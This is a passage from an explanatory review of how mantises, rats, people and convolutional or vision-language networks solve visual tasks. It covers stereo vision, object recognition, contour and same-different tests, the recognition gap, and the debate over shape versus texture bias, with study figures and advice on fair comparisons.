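The researchers then made matching dots bright in one eye and dark in the other, or gave the two eyes unrelated patterns. Mantises did about as well as before. Ten people also tried these versions, and no one's answers depended on whether the disparity indicated a near or a far target. Mantises still succeeded when the dots inside the patch moved up in one eye and down in the other, and when no dots moved and the patch merely switched dots between bright and dark as it passed over them. Only six or seven mantises took part in these last two experiments, but all the results indicate that mantises compare where each eye's image is changing, whatever the change is. There is no evidence that they can judge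 depth this way in a still scene, and they strike only at moving prey.

Nityananda and colleagues concluded that mantises use a fundamentally different algorithm from vertebrates. Later work suggests that the difference lies mostly in the inputs to the comparison between the two eyes. Rosner, von Hadeln and colleagues (2019), in *A neuronal correlate of insect stereopsis*, recorded from neurons in mantis brains and found at least four classes that respond best to particular disparities. A model of cells in the vertebrate visual cortex also described most of these neurons well. In this model, a neuron weights each eye's image, adds the two together and responds once the total passes a threshold. The evidence is still limited in places, since Rosner and colleagues recorded only once from the type of neuron they thought best placed to trigger a strike.

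*A computational model of stereoscopic prey capture in praying mantises* (O'Keeffe, Yap and colleagues, 2022) reproduced much of mantises' behaviour with a single model neuron. The model first squares the change in brightness at each point. A dot that goes from −1 to +1 changes by +2, and one that goes from +1 to −1 changes by −2. Both squares are 4, so it makes no difference if a dot brightens in one eye and darkens in the other. Change near the centre of the neuron's receptive field in each eye excites the neuron, and change in the surrounding area inhibits it.

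O'Keeffe and colleagues fitted the model to real strikes at targets of different sizes and distances. Without further adjustment, it also stopped striking when one eye's image was about 15 degrees higher than the other's, as mantises do. False matches were a harder test, because the model has no other neurons for comparing the wider scene. Its chance of striking still fell from 70% for a real object to 20% for a false match, because the distant objects that create a false match also stimulate the inhibitory surround. Real mantises strike at false matches about half as often as at real objects, so they are fooled more often than the model.

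One such neuron cannot map depth, but a mantis may not need a depth map. Read argues that scientists wrongly took human stereo vision as the standard for all stereo vision. For example, a common test of computer stereo vision scores the depth map a program makes from one pair of still images, and a program that worked like a mantis would fail completely. Such a program might still suit low-power robots, as Newcastle University (2018) suggests. In the experiments, people and mantises both had to tell near from far. But in the wild, a mantis mostly needs to know whether prey is within reach, so the difference in strategy probably comes partly from a difference in task.

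### Rats and people

Object recognition takes many more steps than detecting motion, and researchers cannot yet write it as a short formula. But they can compare which images different species find hard. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with 11 rats and 45 people. The rats learned to touch a picture of an object with a concave body and three spheres in a row, and to avoid one with a convex body and the spheres on a diagonal. The tests used 287 new pairs of pictures, with the objects rotated, moved, resized or lit from another side. On these pairs, the rats were rewarded at random on 80% of trials, so they could not learn the right answers from the rewards.

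People were right 94% of the time and rats 62%. That gap is weak evidence that they used different strategies, because rats also make mistakes when they are distracted or unmotivated. Comparing which pairs each species found hard gives better evidence. Across the 287 pairs, the correlation between rats' and people's accuracy was only 0.18. Chance variation in the answers limits how high this correlation can be, and Schnell and colleagues estimated the limit at about 0.60 from the consistency of each species' results. Dividing 0.18 by 0.60 gives 0.30, so the two species agreed only a little on which pairs were hard.

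The researchers used AlexNet to choose 98 of the pairs. In half of these, the network's early layers were near chance while its later layers did well, and in the other half the reverse was true. Rats did better on the pairs that favoured early layers (65%, against 56% on the others), while people did better on the pairs that favoured later layers. Rats also tended to be more accurate when the objects differed more in brightness (a correlation of 0.39), while people's accuracy was only weakly related to brightness differences (−0.12).

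Schnell and colleagues conclude that rats used a simpler strategy than people. The rats did not rely on brightness alone, because they stayed above chance in training even when the brightness difference was reversed. AlexNet only partly predicted their behavior. Using all its layers together, the correlation between predicted and actual patterns of accuracy was about 0.32, while the highest possible given the rats' own consistency was 0.58.

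### Which parts of an object does an animal use?

Researchers can find out which parts of an object an animal relies on by covering the picture with an opaque mask that has randomly placed holes, called bubbles, which move on every trial. After many trials, they calculate how closely the visibility of each point is related to correct answers. Gosselin and Schyns developed this method for people, and researchers have since used it with pigeons, monkeys and rats.

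Suppose a rat is right on 80% of trials when the tip of an object is visible and 60% when it is hidden, but its accuracy is 70% whether the middle is visible or hidden. The rat is then using the tip but not the middle. Some parts can lower accuracy when they are visible, perhaps because they look like parts of the other object. A map of these differences in accuracy treats each point separately, so it can show that two parts matter without showing whether the rat needs both or can use either one alone.

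In a second method, which needs no mask, researchers create many random deformations of the object and have the animal choose which versions still count as the object. They then subtract the average of the rejected images from the average of the accepted ones. The result is a map of which parts of the image influenced the animal's choices.

In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) revisited three earlier rat experiments, two of which had used these methods. They argued that earlier comparisons had made the task too easy for the network, because rats see blurry images and move their heads. So they blurred the pictures and added noise to match measurements of rat eyesight, and shifted and rotated them to imitate head movements. They then gave the pictures to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet,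 and trained a decoder on each layer to tell the objects apart.

With sharp, steady pictures, VGG-16's first layer beat the rats at recognising objects in new combinations of size and angle, but with the altered pictures the network needed six to eight layers to match them. Its middle layers also best matched the rats' pattern of accuracy across views, with a correlation of about 0.8. When masks covered much of the object, only the last layers did as well as the rats. Blurry eyesight may help with masked objects, since a version of VGG-16 trained on blurred photographs matched the rats best in earlier layers.

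The maps also showed that the rats relied on the same parts of an object more consistently across views than VGG-16 did. One object had three lobes, and the rats relied on the tips of the lobes even when the object was rotated, moved or resized. Muratore and colleagues measured this consistency by undoing each of these changes and calculating how much the important regions in two views overlapped. The overlap was about 30% for individual rats, at most 20% for any layer of the ordinary VGG-16, and about 60% for a program that had every view of the objects stored in advance. Without the realignment, the rats' regions hardly overlapped, so the rats were following parts of the object rather than places on the screen.

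Muratore and colleagues emphasise how sophisticated rats are, while Schnell and colleagues emphasise how simple the rats' strategy is. Much of this contrast arises because Schnell and colleagues compared rats with people, whereas Muratore and colleagues compared them with a network and tested no people. A rat can follow the parts of an object more consistently than VGG-16 does and still use simpler information than a person. Training also differed between the studies. Rats in the mask experiment learned from feedback on masked objects, while Schnell and colleagues' rats had no useful feedback on the test pairs.

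Eyesight is the main point in dispute. Schnell and colleagues did not model the rats' blur or head movements, though they showed people the pictures briefly and away from the centre of gaze to bring human eyesight closer to a rat's. Blurring the network's input might change which of its layers best match their rats, but it could not change the correlation of 0.18, because that compares the rats' answers directly with people's.

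## How can one tell which strategy a system uses?

A system's answers depend not only on its strategy but also on other factors, such as eyesight and attention in rats. To infer a strategy from answers, researchers have to work out which answers each candidate strategy would produce under the test conditions, and then choose images for which those answers differ.

Suppose strategy A has a 90% chance of being right on each image in a set, while strategy B guesses at random between two options. A system gets five of ten images right. The probability of its exact sequence of answers is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006, if it uses A, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if it uses B. The answers are therefore about 165 times as likely under B. Images on which both strategies are equally likely to be right provide no evidence about which one the system uses.

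This calculation compares only the strategies that someone has thought of. A third strategy that also has to guess on these images would explain the answers just as well as B. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes three cases where an obvious conclusion about people and networks turned out to be wrong or premature, often because nobody had considered another explanation.

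### Closed and open contours

A closed contour is a line that joins with itself, like the outline of a triangle. Psychologists think people detect one by contour integration, linking separate pieces of line into a whole. This requires information from distant parts of the image, so Funke and colleagues expected it to be hard for networks.

Funke and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked which image contained a closed contour. Each image had a main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap, and 10 to 25 distracting lines around it, called flankers. People were right 88% of the time. After training on 14,000 of the images, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified 99.95% of new ones correctly.

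The researchers also tested the network on 15 altered versions of the images without further training. It still did well when the contours were curved (as long as they were small), when they had more segments, and when there were no flankers. But its accuracy fell to chance or close to it when the lines had a different width or colour, so it may not have learned what a closed contour is.

A badly placed threshold could have caused such a failure. The network outputs a number and answers "closed" or "open" depending on whether that number is above or below a threshold. White lines might shift all the numbers in one direction, so that the original threshold no longer separates the two kinds of image but a different one would. The researchers therefore picked the best threshold for each altered set, and the network still failed.

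Funke and colleagues expected people to cope with all 15 versions, but they report human results only for the one with white lines. People were right 91% of the time on that version, while the network was near chance. This shows that the network's method depends on how the lines look in a way that people's does not. The network may still be able to follow a contour, because an earlier step might have become so specialised in thin black lines that it no longer detects white ones.

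### A network that sees only small patches

To find out whether a system could do the task without contour integration, Funke and colleagues tested BagNet, a network that cannot combine distant parts of an image into a shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*) made BagNet from ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not enlarge a unit's receptive field. In BagNet-33, no unit before the final averaging step depends on more than 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard ImageNet image.

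BagNet calculates how strongly each patch supports each category, averages this evidence over all the patches and picks the category with the highest average. If four patches support "bicycle" with strengths of 6, 6, 1 and −1, the average is 3 regardless of how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

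This crude method works well on ImageNet. BagNet-33 had the right category among its top five guesses for 87.6% of photographs, and a version using patches of only 17 by 17 pixels matched AlexNet, at 80.5%. The patches also show what the network relies on. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

ImageNet therefore doesn't require a network to learn how the parts of an object fit together. To test whether ordinary networks learn this anyway, Brendel and Bethge covered parts of photographs. In a network that only adds up local evidence, if covering one patch lowers the evidence for a category by 2 and covering a distant patch lowers it by 3, covering both should lower it by 5. VGG-16 came close to adding up this way for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more, so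 they seem to rely more on how distant parts relate.

BagNet-33 reached almost 90% accuracy on the contour images. The researchers had tried to rule out local cues by making the images in matched pairs, with the same flankers and almost the same main contour, but they missed one. The flankers had no short segments, so a loose end on a short segment had to belong to a main contour with a gap. Finding such an end was enough to answer "open".

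The ResNet-50 could have been using the same cue. To check, Funke and colleagues tested both networks on a version of the images in which many flankers had one long and one short segment, so that short loose ends appeared around closed contours too. BagNet-33 failed on these images and ResNet-50 did well, so ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the cue. It might have used other local cues or something more like contour integration, which could also explain the ten-percentage-point gap between its score and BagNet's. Researchers could narrow this down by measuring error consistency, which depends on whether two systems get the same images wrong, or by analysing the circuits inside the network.

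### Is feedback necessary?

A mechanism is sufficient for a task if a system that has it can do the task, and necessary if no system can do the task without it. Evidence from small patches is sufficient to score almost 90% on the contour images, so contour integration is not necessary for that score, though people may still use it.

Funke and colleagues applied this distinction to a claim about feedback. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas the brain also has many connections that carry signals back. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) made the claim after testing feedforward networks with up to six layers on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems that each require finding the rule that separates two groups of line drawings. The networks learned rules about position, such as whether one shape is inside another, but did badly on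 rules about whether two shapes are the same. On one problem that people solve after six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that received each shape through a separate channel, to imitate the effect of attending to one object at a time. It learned the same-different rule easily. They concluded that feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory are probably important for this kind of reasoning. Other researchers cited the work as evidence that feedforward networks cannot learn the rule at all.

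The success of the second network shows at most that separating the shapes is sufficient. A single feedforward network that solves the problems is enough to refute the claim that feedback is necessary. Funke and colleagues found one, a ResNet-50 that scored above 90% on all 23 problems after training on 28,000 images for each.

The same-different problems were still harder for the network to learn. Its accuracy on them fell more than on the others when it had only 1,000 training images, and when it started from random weights instead of those learned on ImageNet. But people taking the test have a lifetime of visual experience, and nobody knows how quickly they would learn the same rules without it.

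Feedback is also hard to distinguish from depth. A network that passes its activity through the same layer three times computes exactly what a feedforward network computes with three identical copies of that layer in a row. The two networks differ only in the parts they need and the time they take, both of which matter for a brain.

People may still use feedback to solve these problems. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* reports that electrical activity recorded from people's scalps differed between judgements of sameness and judgements of position. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign of feedback, through attention and working memory. If they are right, people use feedback even though the task does not require it.

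### Had the network learned what "same" means?

Funke and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 on new drawings made by the same program as the training images, and warned that the result might not hold for other images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained similar networks on one of the problems and tested them on nine new kinds of shape. They measured the probability that a network gives a higher "same" score to a random matching pair than to a random mismatched one, so 0.5 is chance. The networks scored above 0.9 on the original kind of shape and nearly as well on similar outlines, but below 0.7 on arrows, filled shapes and shapes in random colours.

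The networks did better when trained on nine of the ten kinds and tested on the tenth, but they still did poorly on some kinds. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the same-different relation was beyond current convolutional networks. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept, but told Nautilus that researchers should be very careful about claiming that such networks in general cannot learn it.

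Her caution was justified. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took networks that had already learned to match photographs with captions and trained them further on pairs of squiggles. A vision transformer then averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, and a ResNet-50 averaged 83.9%. When the transformer was trained on pairs of photographs instead, it scored 50% on squiggles, which is chance. Photographed objects differ in colour and texture, so a network trained on them can ignore shape, which is the only thing it can compare in squiggles.

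Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small networks that Kim and colleagues had used. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise the sum of the losses L_t(φ) over all kinds of shape t. Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that minimise the sum of

L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

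where ∇L_t(θ) is the slope of the loss and α is the size of a step. The term in brackets is what the weights become after one step of gradient descent on shapes of kind t. Training therefore rewards starting weights from which a little practice on any one kind of shape is enough.

Ordinary training and meta-learning used exactly the same images. With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most kinds of shape. With meta-learning, the network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect, and it reached about 95% on most kinds of shape that were not in its training set. It did worse on three, including arrows. This test may be easier than Puebla and Bowers's, because the network gets a few labelled examples before it answers. Even so, the design that had seemed unable to learn the relation could learn it, so much of the earlier failure came from the training.

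*Mind the GAP* (2024) describes a network that uses a different method, taking a series of glimpses of an image, somewhat as people move their eyes. It also copes well with 13 unfamiliar sets of shapes. Representing objects separately is not enough, however. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks designed to do this generalised no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on some harder tasks that involve comparing relations.

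### The recognition gap

The third case began with a study by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who repeatedly cropped or blurred photographs until fewer than half of their participants could name the object. People's recognition dropped sharply at that point. The size of this drop is called the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision programs shown the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the programs lacked.

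Ullman and colleagues had chosen their crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using BagNet-33 instead of people. They started with the whole photograph. At each step they tried crops a fifth smaller and a version with a fifth less resolution, and kept the one that the network recognised best. They stopped when the network's probability for the right category fell below one half. The recognition gap, which is the drop in that probability between the last recognisable crop and the next reduction, was 0.99 for the network on these crops.

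| Observer | Gap on crops chosen for people | Gap on crops chosen for a network |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | small |
| Networks | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The entry for people on a network's crops comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who used a different search method. By Ullman and colleagues' reasoning, that result would mean that people lack something critical for recognition, which is absurd.

The search itself produces part of the pattern. It stops where one observer's recognition rate falls from above one half to below it, so that observer always has a gap, though it may be small. Another observer's recognition rate need not fall at the same step.

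The 0.99 gap is uncertain because it comes from only three of the nine photographs. BagNet-33 could not reliably recognise the other six even when they were whole. A further test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs also gave a large gap, but only about 60% of them could be used. The human and network gaps also measure different things, since the human gap is a difference between proportions of people, while the network's is a difference between the probabilities it assigns, such as 0.9999 and 0.0002 for a pair of glasses. Networks tend to be overconfident, which may widen their gap. The experiment therefore shows that a network can have a sharp gap too, but not that its gap is sharper than ours. People and networks still differ in which crops they can recognise, so they probably rely on different features.

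### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet they look longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

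Firestone suggests three ways to stop such limits from distorting a comparison. One is to give the network human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network answer "dog" even though people see nothing unusual. When researchers looked for changes that also worked on networks whose input first passed through a model of the retina, the changed photographs looked a little like dogs to people, who tended to answer "dog" after a brief glimpse.

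A second way to make the comparison fair is to put people under the same limits as the network. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. A third way is to adapt the materials to each system, as Funke and colleagues did with the image crops.

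If a system fails because of a performance limit rather than a lack of competence, removing the limit should shrink the difference between it and other systems. Without this test, the distinction could excuse any failure, since there is always some limit to blame. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language.

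Firestone thought same-different judgements were a similar case. Blurry vision could not explain the networks' failure, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and the images did not seem to favour people. He inferred a deep difference between people and those networks, though he allowed that another test might change that conclusion. Gupta and colleagues' result suggests he could have distinguished more sharply between what a network has learned and what its design can learn. Failure on a fair test can show that a trained network has not learned a relation, but the same design might still learn it with different training.

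Newer models raise the same problem. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text tend to answer "same" when they cannot resolve a fine difference. A model that always answered "same" would get every matching pair right without comparing anything. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) found that such models still often fail to match patterns like small-large-small when the objects change. They contain an early circuit that groups images by their objects and a later one that groups them by the relation, and the two compete. A model may therefore represent the relation and still answer wrongly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models as well.

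Treating human vision as the standard can mislead researchers in both directions. On the contour images, a high score looked like evidence of contour integration, while in the study of crops, a network's failure on material chosen for people looked like a missing ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner warns of a related bias, anthropofabulation, which is judging other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do. Firestone notes that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score badly on the behavioural tests of Brain-Score, which rates how brain-like networks are.

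### The steps of a sound comparison

Suppose a network and a group of people can both tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in 95% of ordinary photographs, and someone wants to know whether they do it in the same way.

1. **List the strategies that could produce this score, including ones no person would think of using.** The colour of the skin is an obvious cue. But if most of the ripe tomatoes were photographed in shops and most of the unripe ones on the vine, the background would also work.

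2. **Find out what each cue can achieve alone.** The researcher could cut the tomatoes out of the photographs and train a network on what is left. If it scores 90%, the original photographs are poor evidence that any system looks at the tomato.

3. **Make images on which the strategies disagree,** such as green tomatoes on a shop shelf and red ones on the vine. It helps to change one cue at a time, since a picture that is also darker or blurrier could cause errors for other reasons.

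4. **Match the conditions.** People and the network should have the same possible answers and, as far as possible, the same practice, and people should see the pictures for long enough to show what they can do. Where the conditions cannot match, the researcher should report the difference. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer guidance on the human side of such experiments.

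5. **Test several people and several trained copies of the network.** One copy may have picked up the background by chance. It is also worth checking whether a bias towards one answer explains the errors.

6. **Look for limits that could hide an ability.** If the network calls red tomatoes on the vine unripe, training it on photographs with mixed backgrounds would show whether it can learn to follow skin colour.

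7. **Limit the conclusion to what the tests covered.** The researcher might be able to say that networks of this design, trained on these photographs, give the background more weight than these people do. Whether they would do the same with peaches would need another test.

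## Do networks recognise objects by texture where people use shape?

In the 2010s, many researchers thought that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into objects such as cars. But networks could still recognise photographs with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches, and BagNet, a network that used only small image patches, did well on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues therefore tested whether networks recognise objects mainly by texture, the repeating surface patterns of things like fur or elephant skin.

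Researchers chose 160 photographs of single objects that four networks all classified correctly. People and networks also did well on grey versions. When the objects were turned into black silhouettes or reduced to their edges, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks were trained on photographs, which rarely include anything like a silhouette, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

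### A cat with an elephant's skin

The researchers then made cue-conflict images, in which the shape comes from one category and the texture from another. They used style transfer, a method that relies on a trained network. To combine a cat with elephant skin, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until it meets two conditions. The image has to produce roughly the same activity as the cat photograph in one of the network's later layers, because matching that activity preserves the cat's outline and face. It also has to match the elephant skin in how strongly pairs of units respond together, averaged over all positions. Because the averaging discards locations, the new image has the elephant's wrinkles without their original layout.

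Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 16 categories of shape and the same 16 categories of texture. They left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, after being told that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure of preference is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

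If a network names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 20 / 80 = 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When shown an image of a cat with elephant skin, people almost always answered "cat", while the networks more often answered "elephant". A network trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs, had a similar bias towards texture.

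### Training on restyled photographs

To find out whether the preference for texture was built into the networks, the researchers restyled every photograph in ImageNet to look like a randomly chosen painting. A cat might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer helped to predict the label. BagNet-9, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs but 10% of restyled ones, even after it was trained on restyled images.

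This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, though later arguments about an "inherent" texture bias sometimes obscure that. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to change the preference, by modelling training on how human sight develops.

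Training on restyled photographs also seemed to make the network more robust overall, but only when ordinary photographs were included. On a standard set of 15 image corruptions, ResNet-50's error score (lower is better) was 76.7 after ordinary training, 77.3 after training on restyled images alone and 69.3 after training on both kinds. The network trained only on restyled images coped better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur, so a higher shape bias did not guarantee better overall performance on altered images. On ordinary photographs, the best version was trained on both kinds and then on ordinary ones again. It was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

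### Preference and reliance

A forced choice between two cues shows which one a system prefers, but the system may also depend heavily on the other, as the squares and circles example showed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested dependence on each cue in photographs by suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell.

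They also criticised the cue-conflict images. The "textures" often contain shapes. A bottle texture, for example, comes from a photograph of many bottles side by side. Texture also fills the background, which favours the texture's category in any network that adds up evidence from across the image. The icons on the answer screen showed outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to attend to shape.

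Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the point about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they removed the texture around the object but left it inside the outline. Shape bias rose across their 86 networks, although the networks had not changed. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one that training on restyled images produced with the original test images.

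Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs. They suppressed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole object but leaves many of its parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine patterns while mostly preserving strong edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. People chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

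| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

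The 6 by 6 shuffle impaired every observer the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, and have no inherent texture bias. In a separate test on all of ImageNet, removing local shape impaired recognition more than removing texture did for 88% of the thousand categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls.

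Comparing the columns is risky, however, because the methods do not suppress their cues equally. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while a 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture might look more important if the filter removed more of it. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. When the researchers drew the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over intact photographs, the score of the ResNet-50 with basic training fell considerably, to 54%, though shuffling the pieces lowered it much further, to 7%.

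Comparing observers within a column is safer, since they all saw the same altered photographs. With texture smoothed, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. So the network relied on texture more than people did, though it also relied on shape. Modern training reduced the loss to 13%. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of the networks may have trained on similar images, because modern training often hides or replaces pieces of an image, as some of the suppression methods do. They also note that people's brief glimpses of a few categories may not represent everyday vision.

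The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical and five satellite image collections. Networks trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour, which makes sense for skin and stained tissue. Those trained on satellite images relied most on texture, which helps to identify areas such as fields and residential districts. Losing texture or colour harmed the satellite networks' performance up to 20% less if they had first been trained on ImageNet.

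### Measuring the two cues separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked the claim without a forced choice in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. If people cannot recognise the texture, their choice of the shape is weak evidence of which cue they prefer.

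Shape bias also doesn't measure how well a system recognises either cue. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. A network's shape bias can rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues made separate images of shapes and textures, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They scored a network by where it ranked the right label among a thousand categories, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They calculated its texture preference by dividing its average score for texture by the sum of its averages for texture and shape. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

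The lower figure shows that the network can recognise both cues about equally well in these categories, which the researchers chose because one cue or the other was distinctive. It does not show that the network would ignore texture when the cues conflict. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that recognised both cues better also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs. This is a reason to doubt that networks have to give up texture to improve.

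### Parts and their arrangement

"Shape" can mean local shape, which is the form of a part, such as an ear; global shape, which is the form of the whole object, including its outline; or the arrangement of parts relative to one another. A drawing of a cat with its ears below its chin has the right parts in the wrong arrangement. A network could score well on cue-conflict images by recognising a cat's ear while ignoring where the ear is.

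Doshi and colleagues tested sensitivity to the arrangement of parts with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces might form a wolf, and in another an elephant. To make a pair, an image generator started from random noise and refined it in small steps, each combining changes that made one order look more like a wolf with changes that made the other look more like an elephant. Since both pictures contain the same pieces, a network that just counts local features can tell them apart only by the new features that appear where pieces meet.

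A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible answers for each animal, guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

| Network | Both pictures right |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 77.8% |

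The best networks scored close to people. BagNet's low score suggests that features at the borders between pieces are not enough to do well on this task. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so ImageNet accuracy did not predict the difference between them here. SigLIP was also trained on different images, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the captions.

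Training on restyled images raised shape bias a lot but barely changed the anagram score. It seems to have taught networks to ignore texture without teaching them much about how parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues sharply lowered DINOv2's score by letting each patch in a middle layer use information only from its close neighbours. Blocking only the close neighbours had little effect, so the score depends on relating distant parts of the image.

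Newer networks also do well on other images with misleading local detail. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, distorted photographs in six ways, including rebuilding them as mosaics of small, unrelated pictures and covering them with stickers. Some of the other four distortions destroy texture. The best of 58 vision networks matched or beat the best of 19 people. These images test arrangement less strictly than anagrams do, because a mosaic keeps the rough colours and layout of the original photograph.

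### Models that combine vision and language

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, usually rely on shape more than texture, though less strongly than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original cue-conflict images and a list of possible answers. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Much of the increase over ResNet-50 probably came from the part of the models that processes images, since a version of CLIP that many of them contain had a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

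Changing the wording of the prompt also shifted one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. People have limited control over their shape bias too. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to go by texture, their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024, which newer ones have replaced. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open-weight models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. The most relevant one combined the coarse, blurry structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while no model chose it more than 61.0% of the time. Fine detail includes sharp contours as well as texture, so the test does not measure shape bias, but it does show that people and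 models still use images differently.

Prompts tuned to favour the coarse object raised the share to at most 67.5% in the four models given them. Adding a small set of trained inputs to the image-processing part raised it to about 99% in two models. The models could therefore follow the coarse structure, but their preference was hard to change with words.

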